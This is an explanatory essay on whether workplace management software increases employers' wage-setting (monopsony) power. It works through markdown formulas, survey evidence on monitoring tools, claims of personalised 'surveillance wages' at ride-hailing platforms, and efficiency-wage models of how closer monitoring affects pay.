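# Algorithmic Management and Employers' Power to Set Wages

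## Wage-setting power and management by software

Algorithmic management is the use of software to monitor, allocate, schedule, evaluate, pay or discipline workers, whether or not the software uses artificial intelligence. Ride-hailing and delivery companies depend on it, and many warehouses, call centres and offices use some version of it. Monopsony power is an employer's ability to cut pay without losing all its workers. Most employers had some of this power long before they had the software, and it is still unclear whether the software gives them more of it or only new ways to use what they already had. The answer affects the choice of remedy. Making it easier to change jobs helps if the software makes it harder for workers to leave, but helps less if the software only lets employers bargain harder.

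### What happens when a firm cuts pay

In a textbook competitive market, a firm that cut pay by one percent while other employers kept theirs the same would lose its whole workforce, because every worker could get an equivalent job at the old wage. Real firms lose a few workers, and usually not all at once. Naidu and Dube (2024), in *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets*, estimate that even in large cities in rich countries, a 10% cut would lead perhaps 20 to 30% of workers to leave. The share is often lower among women, and lower still in developing economies.

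Economists express this response as the firm-specific labour supply elasticity, written η (eta): the percentage change in a firm's workforce when it alone changes its wage by one percent. If a one percent wage cut shrinks the workforce by two percent, η is 2. Under perfect competition η is infinite, and a lower η means more monopsony power. *Monopsony Makes it Big*, a review of the field by Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), suggests that values below about 10 amount to meaningful power. The economist Joan Robinson, who brought the word "monopsony" into use in 1933, took it from the Greek for a single buyer, but a firm with hundreds of rivals also has monopsony power if its workers would not readily move to them. A very large employer may have little if its workers regard other jobs as close substitutes.

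How far such a firm will push wages down depends on what its workers bring in. Call the extra revenue from one more hour of work the marginal revenue product, p. Let w be the hourly wage and L(w) the number of people willing to work for the firm at that wage, and assume that everyone produces the same p and receives the same w. Hourly profit is then (p − w) × L(w). A small raise attracts extra workers, each of whom earns the firm p − w, but the firm must also give the raise to everyone already there. It stops raising pay at the point where the gain equals the cost:

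(p − w) × L′(w) = L(w)

Here L′(w) is the number of extra workers that an extra dollar of pay attracts. Since η equals w × L′(w) / L(w), dividing both sides by w × L′(w) gives (p − w) / w = 1/η, and therefore:

wage = η / (1 + η) × marginal revenue product

Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, reaches the same rule from the workers' side. Each worker has an outside option, which is what they would have if they left the employer, with or without another job. L(w) is the number of people whose outside option is worth less than w, and the firm cannot see who those people are.

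If a worker's hour brings in $24, a firm with an η of 2 pays two thirds of that, or $16. With an η of 4 it pays $19.20, and with an η of 9, $21.60. In the first case, a firm with 100 workers that raises pay by one percent, or 16 cents, spends $16 more an hour on its existing staff. It also gains two workers who each bring in $8 more than their wage, which offsets the $16, so the firm has no reason to change the wage. The $8 is the markdown, the gap between marginal revenue product and wage. Kline states it as a share of the product (one third here) and Caldwell and colleagues as a share of the wage (one half), so a reader comparing estimates has to check which definition is used.

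### Where the power comes from

The word monopsony brings to mind wage-setting power that comes from having few employers in a market. In a standard model of competition among a handful of firms, a firm's η equals the elasticity of labour supply to the whole market divided by that firm's share of employment. If the market-wide elasticity is 0.5, an employer with a quarter of the jobs has an η of 2, and one with a twentieth of them has an η of 10. If this were the only source of wage-setting power, a warehouse or café in a big city would have almost no power over pay.

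But jobs also differ in ways that workers care about, such as the commute, the hours, the colleagues and the supervisor's manner. A firm that cuts pay therefore loses only the workers who barely preferred its job to their next best option. Based on two recent studies, Caldwell and colleagues think these differences are probably the largest source of monopsony power. Naidu and Dube describe related experiments in which Walmart employees valued fair treatment and predictable schedules, both of which management software can alter.

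Employers also have power over wages because workers know of only some of the vacancies open to them, often through friends and former colleagues. Workers cannot respond to a pay cut by moving to a job they have never heard of. Contracts and laws can limit their choices further. In the United Arab Emirates, migrant workers had needed their employer's consent to move until a reform made it easier to change jobs when a contract expired. Caldwell and colleagues report that η rose from 1 to 2.5. Under the rule, the wage of the worker who brings in $24 an hour would rise from $12 to about $17. The case is unusual, but it shows that monopsony power can change quickly when workers become more or less free to move.

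### How large η is

The cleanest way to measure η is to offer different wages at random and count how many people accept each offer. Few employers will agree to this, but the Mexican government did when it recruited staff for a regional development programme, and the responses implied an η of 2.15. Most researchers have to rely instead on events that change pay or staffing at one firm for reasons outside the labour market.

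Caldwell and colleagues collected 73 studies of both kinds, and of several others, from many countries and industries. The median estimate of η is 1.9 and the mean 3.0, and the middle half of the estimates runs from 1.2 to 3.7. At $24 of marginal revenue product, that middle half corresponds to wages between roughly $13.10 and $18.90, which is a wide range for anyone who wants to know what a particular worker is losing. Part of the spread comes from method, as their breakdown of 69 of the estimates makes plain:

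| How the study arrives at η | Studies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments that vary pay | 7 | 2.13 | 1.96 |
| Outside events that change a firm's pay | 16 | 1.42 | 2.04 |
| Outside events that change demand for a firm's product | 9 | 3.87 | 4.14 |
| Estimates of workers' marginal revenue product | 6 | 2.23 | 3.02 |
| Calibrated economic models | 5 | 1.73 | 2.19 |
| Comparisons without any such event | 26 | 1.48 | 1.67 |

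The high estimates of η come from studies of demand. A builder that wins a government contract needs more staff, and besides raising pay it may advertise harder or improve conditions. Attributing all the resulting growth in employment to the wage makes η too high. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because one team that studied construction firms after procurement auctions found no changes in benefits or safety and still estimated an η of about 4.

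Workers need months or years to find a better job, so a study that follows them for a few weeks will miss most of those who eventually leave. Bassier and Manning, whose work the review cites, estimate η at 1 to 2 in the short run and 4 to 6 in the long run in the same setting. Experiments tend to be short, so they probably overstate the power of an employer considering a permanent wage cut.

Studies that start from marginal revenue product have a different weakness, because they infer η from the gap between product and pay by assuming that firms follow the rule above. If a firm pays more than the rule implies, perhaps to get more effort from its staff, these studies will underestimate its power. Some of the variation in the estimates is surely real. Mandated raises for nurses at American veterans' hospitals implied an η of 0.1, whereas living-wage rules that bound one large company in London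 implied 4.6.

The lowest estimates of η warrant caution. Kline cites an average of 4.5 among studies in the leading economics journals, which would put wages at about 82% of marginal revenue product, and points out that monopsony models often imply larger profit margins than firms are likely to earn. Caldwell and colleagues run a similar check on the whole economy and find that an η of 3 would put labour's share of income between 47% and 60%. The bottom of that range is well below the actual share. The evidence for widespread monopsony power is strong, but the rule gives the wage a firm would choose if its only concern were attracting and keeping workers, and few firms are in that position.

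### Having the power and using it

A minimum wage is the simplest case of an employer having power it cannot use. The firm in the earlier example, with an η of 2 and a marginal revenue product of $24, would choose to pay $16. If the law sets a floor of $20, the firm pays $20 and the markdown shrinks from $8 to $4. A floor of $24 eliminates the markdown, but the firm still has its power, because a one percent pay cut would not make all its workers leave, and it could return to $16 if the law were repealed. Caldwell and colleagues therefore define monopsony power by η, which describes the firm's surroundings, and treat the markdown as part of the firm's behavior.

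Custom can also restrain employers from using their power to set wages. Many large companies pay the same wage for a job everywhere, regardless of local market conditions, and workers resent earning less than their coworkers. When such restraints weaken, pay can fall even if workers' outside options have not changed. Acemoglu and co-authors found something like this in the United States and Denmark. After companies brought in managers with business degrees, wages fell, more workers quit, profits rose, and productivity did not change. Caldwell and colleagues take this as a sign that the new managers used power their predecessors had not used.

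Management software could work in the same way, so a fall in wages or a wider markdown after a firm installs it would not prove that monopsony power had grown. Pay that differs between workers or rewards effort also proves nothing about η, since a firm in a highly competitive market might use piece rates.

### What the software does

The most detailed inventory of these tools comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. It defines algorithmic management as the use of technological tools to automate, fully or partly, tasks that human managers used to do, and it includes tools that only collect data on workers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists fifteen uses. Some tools instruct workers by drawing up schedules, assigning tasks and clients, and explaining how to do a job. Others monitor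 working time, speed, location, fatigue, or the content and tone of calls and emails. The rest evaluate workers by setting targets, ranking them on a leaderboard, and rewarding or sanctioning performance. The list doesn't include setting a worker's basic wage, so the OECD's figures are little help in estimating how many employers let software decide pay.

*Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) identifies the ride-hailing company Uber as an early user of algorithmic control. Gig platforms like it often use software to govern tasks, evaluation and pay together. For drivers, the app handles nearly everything that a taxi firm's dispatcher and manager once did.

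Across the warehouse industry, algorithms score workers, and human managers still use the scores as grounds for a sanction or dismissal. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) examines the labour-tracking systems in Amazon's fulfilment centres and the metrics they produce. It also draws on earlier research in which this sort of monitoring worked best on people who were unused to stable employment and had few other jobs to go to. If that is right, the software has the most effect where η is likely to be low already, which makes it difficult to tell whether workers comply because of the tracking or because they lack alternatives.

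### How common it is

The OECD's survey covered more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. Between June and August 2024, the polling company Ipsos questioned mid-level managers about workplaces of 20 or more people. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one of the fifteen tools, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. These figures don't measure how intensively firms use the tools, because a firm with only a rota program counts the same as one that tracks speed, location and tone of voice. The OECD's *AI and work* gives a better idea of intensity. It reports that 76% of American managers said their firm had ten or more of the tools, while European firms most often had between three and five.

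The gap is widest for discipline. Managers at about 67% of American firms said their firm provided software to sanction poor performance, against 4% in the four European countries and 1% in Japan. Stan (2026) reported these survey figures in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*. The full survey results appeared in the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, a working paper by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu from February 2025. The OECD's shorter brief does not break this tool down by country, but its six-country average of 14% matches the average of these figures when each country is counted equally. The percentages do not measure how often firms used the software or how many workers it affected, and American managers may have understood the question more broadly than German ones.

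Surveys of workers give lower numbers. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. Among workers, 37% had their hours digitally monitored and 24% had their working time allocated automatically. About 7%, mostly in mining, transport and logistics, were physically tracked and also received instructions from an algorithm. This combination, the closest to warehouse work, was associated with more stress and less autonomy. Another 9%, many of them in finance and insurance, had software both monitoring their activity and evaluating it. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) puts the share at 42.3% of EU workers but only 14.5% of firms, and attributes the OECD's higher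 totals to the broader definition the OECD uses. The share is large in the most exposed sectors. In a survey of Nordic union members published in 2024 by FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, 76% of workers in sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing had experienced at least one form of algorithmic management.

AI probably accounts for the smaller part of algorithmic management, though nobody seems to have a firm percentage. Stan writes that most of the tools in the OECD survey are not AI, while the OECD brief describes them only as "not necessarily AI-powered". A rota program or a scanner that counts parcels per hour needs no machine learning, and *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, notes that algorithmic management is older than generative AI. The 30% of EU workers who told Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues that they had used AI at work were mostly using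 chatbots to write and translate, which is different from being managed with AI. All these surveys date from 2024 and early 2025, and the AI share has very likely grown since. Whether the software uses AI matters less for wages than what it lets an employer know and do.

### How software could affect wages

Algorithmic management could lower pay in several ways. An employer with enough data could estimate each worker's reservation wage, the lowest pay the worker will accept, and personalise pay, offering different amounts for the same work. Closer monitoring could erode the efficiency-wage premium, the extra that some employers pay so that workers have something to lose by slacking. Schedules that change at short notice could leave workers unable to hold a second job or look for a better one, which would lower η. Drivers and couriers would find it harder to leave a platform if their good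 ratings didn't count on rival platforms. Wages at employers that buy pay-setting software from the same supplier could move together, much as if the employers had agreed on them.

Software could also raise wages. Apps make it easier to work for two platforms at once and pick the better offer (multi-apping), which would raise η. Constant tracking could make a job so unpleasant that the employer has to pay more to keep it filled. And if better allocation of work raised the marginal revenue product of an hour from $24 to $27, a firm with an η of 2 would raise its wage from $16 to $18, and its markdown would grow from $8 to $9.

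## The view that software lets employers pay each worker the least they will accept

Two American law professors, Veena Dubal and Zephyr Teachout, mainly developed the argument that employers can use data to find the lowest wage each worker will accept. Dubal's work on it draws on several years of fieldwork among ride-hailing drivers in California, before and after the companies won a 2020 ballot measure exempting drivers from the state's ordinary minimum wage. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Dubal (2023) reports that many drivers could not say, even afterwards, how much they had earned or whether they had lost money.

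Part of a driver's pay comes from surge multipliers and bonuses, which Dubal calls wage manipulators. She believes Uber adjusts them using what its systems have learned about each driver's habits and income target, so two drivers in the same area at the same time may see different offers. Drivers also spend roughly 40% of their working time waiting for a trip, without pay. A company that wants cars close to every customer benefits from keeping drivers waiting, as long as they don't give up and go home. A driver who gets $12 a trip makes $36 an hour with three trips and $24 with two, so whoever allocates the trips can change hourly pay without changing any fares. Dubal suggests that the software may predict how long each driver will put up with waiting, though that is conjecture.

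Employers have long used commissions and piece rates, which also give people different pay for an hour's work. Dubal considers the newer method different because the formula keeps changing and the workers cannot see it. A fruit picker on piece rates can check her pay by counting the crates, but a driver can only guess why today's offer is lower than yesterday's. The company, meanwhile, has a record of every offer the driver took or turned down. Dubal traces the method to consumer pricing, where some sellers charge each customer as much as they think the customer will pay. She attributes its use on drivers to their legal status as contractors. A company that orders contractors to be in a certain place at a certain time risks having a court treat them as employees, so it steers them with pay instead.

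Teachout (2022), in *When Big Brother Is Your Boss*, calls the trend "surveillance wages". She predicted that within ten years people would come to accept constantly changing, individual wages unless someone stopped the trend. Her worry extends well beyond drivers. An employer could combine its own monitoring with credit reports and social media data bought from brokers, and offer less to a worker in debt because that worker is less free to look elsewhere. But in *Surveillance Wages*, she concedes that this kind of pay-setting has the fewest examples.

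Dubal and Teachout both consider the practice unfair even if average pay does not fall. Dubal appeals to two principles in American wage law, a minimum hourly wage and equal pay for equal work. She argues that people who do the same job equally well at the same time should not receive different amounts for reasons nobody will explain, and she would ban the practice. She also objects to making people gamble for a living, which is how the drivers who depended most on the work described it. The burden falls mainly on immigrants and racial minorities. Lyft estimates that racial minorities alone make up 73% of its American drivers. Teachout is more concerned with domination. She argues that workers who know their employer is rewarding, punishing or experimenting on them, but never know which, live in a state of "rational paranoia" and may keep their political opinions to themselves. In the Washington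 Center for Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* (2025), Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón add that drivers who earned less than others for the same work wondered what they were doing wrong, and that the resentment made it harder to organise.

### Ten workers and one employer

An employer that cannot tell workers apart has to offer them all the same wage. If ten workers each bring in $20 an hour and their reservation wages, the least they will accept, are $11, $12 and so on up to $20, an employer offering $15 hires five of them and earns $5 on each, or $25 an hour. Those five would have worked for between $11 and $15, so together they receive $10 an hour more than the least they would have accepted, which economists call their surplus.

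To hire a sixth worker, the firm would have to post a wage of $16. It would make $4 from the sixth worker after paying that wage, but paying each of the first five an extra dollar would cost it $5. So the firm stops at five, even though four of the people it leaves out would produce more than the pay they require.

Now suppose the employer knows every worker's reservation wage and pays each of them exactly that. It can hire the sixth worker at $16 without raising anyone else's pay, and it can keep hiring this way up to the tenth, on whom it breaks even.

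| | One posted wage of $15 | Perfectly personalised pay |
|---|---|---|
| Workers hired | 5 | 10 |
| Average wage | $15 | $15.50 |
| Employer's profit per hour | $25 | $45 |
| Workers' surplus per hour | $10 | $0 |
| Total gain per hour | $35 | $45 |

Personalised pay is more efficient because it lets the employer hire more people whose work is worth more than the least they will accept. The extra work creates a surplus of $10 an hour. The employer keeps all of it, along with the $10 of surplus that the first five workers used to have. Those five workers' average wage falls from $15 to $13, and the one with the lowest reservation wage loses $4 an hour. The five new workers are no better off than before, because they are paid only the least they will accept. Average pay across all ten workers still rises, because the new workers have the highest reservation wages, and the average markdown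 shrinks from $5 to $4.50. Anyone who looked only at those two averages would wrongly conclude that workers had gained.

Under personalised pay, a worker paid $11 can produce as much as one paid $20. Some people will accept low pay because they enjoy the job, but others accept it because they have debts or no other offer, and employers pay these workers the least.

At the posted wage of $15, η is 3, since a one-dollar cut (6.7%) would lose the firm one worker in five (20%). The rule from the previous section then gives a wage of three quarters of $20, which is $15. But the rule assumes that an employer has to give everyone the raise it offers to attract one more worker. If it can raise one person's pay alone, η no longer determines the wage. Suppose the four workers with the lowest reservation wages all had a reservation wage of $14, instead of $11, $12, $13 and $14. A one-dollar cut would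 still lose one worker in five, so η and the best posted wage would not change. Under personalised pay, however, those four would earn $56 an hour between them instead of $50. η does not measure how much further the firm could have cut the pay of those who stayed, which an employer also needs to know to personalise pay.

The employer in this example has no more monopsony power than before, because its workers' alternatives have not changed. It has found a more profitable way to exploit how poor those alternatives are. If all ten could earn $20 elsewhere, data about them would not help it pay them less. Workers could also benefit from the same data if employers compete for them. In *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition*, a survey of research on sellers who remember their customers, Fudenberg and Villas-Boas (2005) find that industry profits can fall when every firm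 uses such information, because the firms poach each other's customers with special offers. Two platforms with good data on the same drivers might likewise each bid for the drivers the other underpays.

Dubal's fieldwork suggests that monopsony power itself could grow when drivers cannot work out their hourly earnings. These drivers will find it hard to tell when another job pays better, and may be slower to leave after a pay cut. That would lower η, though this kind of fieldwork cannot establish by how much.

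### Learning from refusals

Employers do not start out knowing their workers' reservation wages, but a platform can infer them by making each worker repeated offers and recording the answers. A driver who accepts $15 for an hour's work has a reservation wage of $15 or less, and one who refuses has a higher one. The next offer can split the remaining range again. With ten possible reservation wages, four offers are enough to identify a worker's, provided that the jobs are alike and the worker accepts every offer that meets it.

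Workers may have good reason not to. Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, studied a seller who deals repeatedly with a buyer. Only the buyer knows what the good is worth to them, and the seller may be unable to promise not to take advantage of what it learns. The same logic applies to wages. If each of the ten workers in the earlier example can work at most one hour on each of two days, the employer can base its second offer to a worker on that worker's answer to the first.

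Suppose the workers think only about the current day, and the employer offers everyone $14 on the first day. The four with reservation wages of $11 to $14 accept and the other six refuse. On the second day the employer offers $14 again to the four who accepted and $17 to the six who refused, and three of those six accept. The employer earns $24 on the first day and $33 on the second, for a total of $57, compared with the $50 it would earn by posting $15 on both days.

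Workers who look ahead can gain more by refusing the first offer. Someone with a reservation wage of $14 gains nothing by accepting $14 on both days, but gains $3 by refusing on the first day and accepting $17 on the second. Someone with a reservation wage of $13 gains $2 by accepting twice and $4 by refusing first. At a reservation wage of $12, the gains are $4 and $5.

The employer therefore has to pay workers to reveal how little they would accept. If workers slightly prefer a dollar today to a dollar tomorrow, it must offer just under $17 on the first day to get the same four to accept. Its first-day profit drops from $24 to about $12 and its total profit to about $45, less than it would have made by posting $15 and ignoring workers' answers.

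Fudenberg and Villas-Boas derive the general result for customers, which is that a monopolist earns more by committing to ignore their past choices if they care about the future as much as it does. If customers are short-sighted and the monopolist is not, using their past choices can raise its profit. The ratchet effect is the penalty people suffer for revealing what they would have accepted. It can make them cautious for a long time. According to Liang's summary of *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, a seller who cannot commit learns very little in the early stages.

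Refusing early offers helps only workers who know that the platform learns from refusals, expect to be there for the later offers and can afford to lose the work in the meantime. A driver who needs money for tonight's petrol may have to take the first trip. Refusal is also less effective when the platform can pass the trip to someone else at once, which the two-day example leaves out. The secrecy Dubal complains about also matters economically, because workers who don't know how an employer uses their answers are more likely to behave like the short-sighted workers in the example, whose behaviour is worth about $12 to the employer.

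### Personalised pay and pay that varies

Two drivers can earn very different amounts without personalised pay. Surge pay rises for everyone in a busy district in response to demand, and a long airport run pays more than a short trip because it is a different task. Pay is personalised only if two workers would be offered different amounts for the same task at the same place and time because of data about them. Even then, the data might concern the quality of their work rather than the least they would accept.

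Teachout's classification has separate categories for pay tied to measured productivity, games and bonuses, pay shaped by a worker's behaviour, pay that follows supply and demand, and experiments. A company that randomly assigns two bonuses to see which works better pays people differently without tailoring either bonus to anyone. Dubal's term, algorithmic wage discrimination, is broader than personalised pay. It covers different hourly pay for broadly similar work when ever-changing formulas set that pay from detailed data on location, behaviour, supply, demand or other factors. Surge pay could count even if every driver nearby got the same multiplier.

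Dubal's broader term makes some of the evidence look stronger than it is. She cites a study of Seattle drivers by the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich, which found that hourly earnings near the top of the range were more than $20 higher than those near the bottom in a single week. Some of those drivers will have worked busier hours or better districts. Others will have refused more poor offers, which raises a driver's average pay per trip even if all drivers see the same offers.

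Dubal and Negrón describe Nicole, a health-care worker who drove for Lyft on Saturdays until she had made $200. Within two months her daily earnings had fallen by as much as $50, and they fell by another $50 over the following year. The platform might have learned her target and paid her less, but a general cut in fares or more people driving on Saturday mornings could also explain the decline.

Comparisons between drivers in the same place provide stronger evidence. According to Dubal, videos posted by drivers show people sitting next to each other receiving different base pay for the same ride. Michigan Public (2023) carried a story from the broadcaster NPR about siblings whom Uber had offered different pay and who could only guess why. Such cases rule out most effects of place and time. But drivers are more likely to share a surprising difference than two matching offers, so a few examples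 don't show how common the differences are. Some of the differences also have ordinary explanations, such as the extra dollar a ride that Uber said it paid drivers of electric cars.

### Uber's denials

Uber rejects the accusation. In a 2021 letter to a British group that campaigns for workers' access to data, it called the suggestion that it varied pay by profiling users "completely unfounded and factually incorrect". Dubal responded that outsiders had no way to judge whether this was true. In 2023, Uber told NPR that it did not personalise fares to individual drivers. A longer version of that statement, published by WFDD (2023), specifically mentions acceptance rates and total earnings.

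If Uber does ignore acceptance rates, it cannot be learning from refusals in the way described above, at least when it sets fares. The statement is less clear about bonuses, and about which driver receives a trip first and how long the others wait, which are central to Dubal's account. In 2017 Uber's head of product told Bloomberg that the company used machine learning to estimate what groups of customers would pay on particular routes at particular times. That is related to estimating what one driver will accept, but it is not the same. Researchers have since used drivers' own trip records to test the accusation. One of these studies, *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2026), finds that pay became more personalised after Uber changed how it set fares.

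### Claims that the practice is spreading

Teachout and Dubal both see ride-hailing as a preview of what will happen in ordinary jobs. The main evidence that this has begun is Dubal and Negrón's review of 500 companies that sell AI products for managing workers. They judged 20, or 4%, to be at high risk of enabling surveillance pay. Of these 20, five made products for customer service, four for health care, one for delivery firms and one for manufacturers, while the other nine sold tools for use across several industries. Sixteen connected their products directly to payroll or personnel systems, and most did not let workers see the data or logic behind a pay decision.

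Dubal and Negrón reviewed what vendors sell, and they name several large companies as users of these tools. They did not have the employers' pay records, so they could not establish how many employers let the software set wages or whether pay fell at those that did. They therefore write that they "suspect" some uses and call others "very likely". Later reports that the practice has spread often rely on this review, including Sheera's *Gig Companies Are Using Your Data* (2026).

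Many of the products in the review link pay tiers, bonuses or penalties to productivity and customer satisfaction rather than estimating reservation wages. This may be harsh or inaccurate, but it is pay for performance. Dubal makes the same distinction in the introduction to *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*. She finds pay based on productivity alone mostly among employees, while pay that also uses supply, demand and personal data to minimise labour costs appears mostly in on-demand work with contractors.

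One of her examples from ordinary employment is IBM Japan, which in 2019 introduced a "compensation advisor" built on its Watson software. A union complained to Tokyo's labour relations commission that the company was using the software against union members, whose average performance rating for that summer's bonus was 63.6%, compared with 100% for other staff. IBM refused to disclose what data the system used. If the union is right, the company punished people for organising, which is a serious abuse but different from finding the lowest pay they would accept.

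In her more recent *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Negrón writes that pay-setting by algorithm is established in app-based work but rarely appears elsewhere as a separate tool. In other workplaces, it takes the form of rules inside timekeeping and payroll systems, such as automatic deductions, edits to recorded hours, and flags that determine who qualifies for a bonus. These rules can reduce workers' pay without estimating the least they would accept.

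Personalised pay may be most likely to appear next in nursing. The AI Now Institute's *Life Under the Algorithm* cites research on apps that allocate nurses' shifts and set their pay. An app that offers a nurse one shift at a time can collect information from each refusal, as a ride-hailing platform could. A supermarket that pays all its cashiers the same hourly rate gets far less information, because the only offer a cashier can refuse is the job.

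## The view that closer monitoring removes a reason to pay well

A supermarket that pays all its cashiers the same hourly rate may still be able to use software to lower that rate. Employers who cannot see how hard people work have a reason to pay well, because workers are afraid of losing a good job. If software shows who is slacking, employers can rely less on that fear and more on catching people.

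The best-known version of the argument began as an explanation of unemployment. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, asked why wages don't fall when unemployed people would work for less. In their model, workers dislike effort and lose their jobs if the employer catches them slacking. With full employment, dismissal would be no punishment, because they could get an identical job at once. Each firm therefore tries to pay more than the others. When they all do so, no firm pays more than the rest, but the higher wages lead firms to hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment gives workers a reason to fear dismissal.

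The lowest wage that prevents slacking in this model is:

wage = benefits + c + (c / q) × (s / u + r)

Here c is the dollar cost to the worker of an hour's effort, and q is the yearly rate at which employers catch slackers. The share of jobs that end each year for other reasons is s, the unemployment rate is u, and r is the yearly rate at which workers discount the future. Suppose unemployment benefits are worth $6 an hour, c is $2, q is 1, s is 20% and r is 5%. With 5% unemployment, firms have to pay $16.10 an hour. Doubling q lowers this to $12.05, almost the same wage that doubling unemployment would produce.

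Firms would hire more people at the lower wage, so workers would have less to fear from dismissal and part of that fall would reverse. Better monitoring still leaves wages and unemployment lower than before. It does not create a markdown, since firms in this model hire until the last worker's marginal revenue product equals the wage. Shapiro and Stiglitz also show that firms may monitor too much. If output rises in proportion to employment, a tax on monitoring would help, because the saving on supervision would exceed the output lost through slightly lower employment.

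Samuel Bowles, an economist then working in the Marxist tradition, published a similar argument in 1985. The Spanish translation, *El proceso de producción en una economía competitiva* (Bowles 1995), treats pay and surveillance as two ways of getting effort from workers, which employers combine as cheaply as they can. If surveillance cost nothing, employers would use it instead of the threat of lost income, and workers would no longer earn more than they could expect elsewhere. Bowles and a colleague estimated that losing a job in 1983 cost a production worker about half a year's after-tax income.

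Bowles adds that the employer's cheapest combination of monitoring and pay can be wasteful. Supervisors and cameras use up resources, while a higher wage only moves money from the employer to the worker. A firm might choose a machine that needs more labour and materials for the same output if the machine records what its operators are doing.

### More effort for the same pay

Skott and Guy (2007), in *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change*, apply the argument to information technology. Before the 1980s, a trucking company knew only roughly where its drivers were. Satellites now often track the truck and even the behaviour of its engine. The driver needs the same skills as before but can take less advantage of slack in the schedule, and the company can use the data to remove that slack. Skott and Guy offer such changes as an alternative to the view that computers widened inequality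 by making skill more valuable.

The simulations start with two identical groups of workers and then improve the monitoring of one group. Employers gain mostly by getting more effort from that group. The wage stays at 1.25 times what a worker could expect after losing the job, so it falls only if that amount falls.

Whether closer monitoring lowers the monitored group's wage depends on how easily employers can replace one group's work with the other's. If they can do this fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 1), the monitored group's wage rises by 29% and its unemployment rate falls from 21% to 18%. These workers are better off even after allowing for the extra effort, because better monitoring has made more of them worth employing. If the groups can hardly replace each other, the extra effort is worth much less to employers, since they need the other group's work to make use of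 it. The monitored group's wage then falls by 43% and its unemployment rate rises to 25%, while the other group's wage rises by 82%.

Skott and Guy think the realistic cases have an elasticity below 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, the monitored workers' wage ends up about 4% higher, but they put in about 50% more effort. A study that measured only their hourly pay would miss the rise in effort, which is nearly all of the change.

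### Monitoring and monopsony power together

Caldwell and colleagues combine the labour-discipline argument with monopsony power. Suppose that effort costs a worker c dollars an hour and that the employer catches and fires a slacker with probability P. Someone who works hard ends up with w − c, the wage minus the cost of the effort. Someone who slacks keeps the full wage with probability 1 − P, and otherwise gets only the outside option, b. Working hard is at least as good as slacking if:

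w − c ≥ (1 − P) × w + P × b

This rearranges to w ≥ b + c/P, so the efficiency-wage premium is c/P. If effort costs $2 and the employer catches one slacker in four, the premium is $8. Of that, $2 pays for the effort and the other $6 gives the worker something to lose. An employer that catches every slacker needs a premium of only $2.

Assume for now that the employer can find out applicants' outside options before hiring, but has to pay everyone the same wage. It then hires only people who would work hard at that wage. Its best wage follows from the basic markdown rule, applied to whatever is left of the marginal revenue product after the premium. With a product of $24 and a premium of $8, $16 is left. If η is 2, the employer pays two thirds of the $16, or $10.67, plus the premium, which makes $18.67. In general, if η is the same at every wage:

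wage = (η × marginal revenue product + premium) / (1 + η)

The table compares two employers that differ only in how many slackers they catch. It assumes that every worker brings in $24 an hour, however many the firm employs, and leaves out the cost of monitoring.

| | Catches one slacker in four | Catches every slacker |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $8.00 | $2.00 |
| Wage | $18.67 | $16.67 |
| Wage minus the cost of effort | $16.67 | $14.67 |
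| Markdown | $5.33 | $7.33 |
| Workers employed | 100 | 189 |
| Employer's profit per hour | $533 | $1,386 |
| η | 2 | 2 |

Employment rises because the employer can trust more people to work. Before the change, someone with an outside option of $12 would have taken the job at $18.67, but the employer turned them away because they had too little to lose by slacking. With perfect monitoring, the employer hires them at $16.67, and after the cost of effort they are $2.67 an hour better off than elsewhere. The original 100 workers each lose $2 an hour, or $200 in total, while the 89 new workers gain about $169 in total. Workers as a group therefore lose about $31 an hour, and the employer gains a great deal. If each extra worker brought in less than the one before, the employer would hire fewer of them and the wage would fall further.

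The markdown has widened by $2 although the employer has no more monopsony power than before. Workers' outside options are the same, and so is the percentage of people who would stop wanting the job after a one percent pay cut. A researcher who used the basic rule to infer η from the markdown would estimate 3.5 before the change and about 2.3 afterwards. This would wrongly look like a large increase in monopsony power. Caldwell and colleagues recommend studying quits or applications instead, since these depend less on whom the employer chooses to hire.

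Monopsony power affects how much the monitoring lowers wages. When η is 2, the $6 fall in the premium lowers the wage by $2. The same monitoring would lower the wage by 60 cents if η were 9, and by $3 if η were 1. Monitoring therefore reduces pay less for workers with good alternatives.

### When the employer cannot tell who will slack

Most employers know little about an applicant's alternatives, so some of the people they hire will have alternatives good enough that they slack anyway. Caldwell and colleagues show that such an employer still marks the wage down from marginal revenue product in the usual way, but has to adjust that product for effort. Better monitoring can then raise or lower the wage.

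Closer monitoring raises the wage in the following example. η is still 2, a hard-working employee still produces $24 and effort still costs the employee $2. An employer that catches two slackers in three needs a premium of $3. Its most profitable wage is $12, at which only 56% of its staff work hard. If it catches four in five, the premium falls to $2.50, the share working hard rises to 65% and the most profitable wage rises to $12.90. The average employee produces more, so the employer is willing to pay more to attract people.

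Closer monitoring can lower wages if the value of extra effort to the firm falls quickly as staff work harder. When many staff slack, effort is scarce, and the firm pays more to obtain it. Monitoring makes effort less scarce, so the firm has less reason to pay the higher wage.

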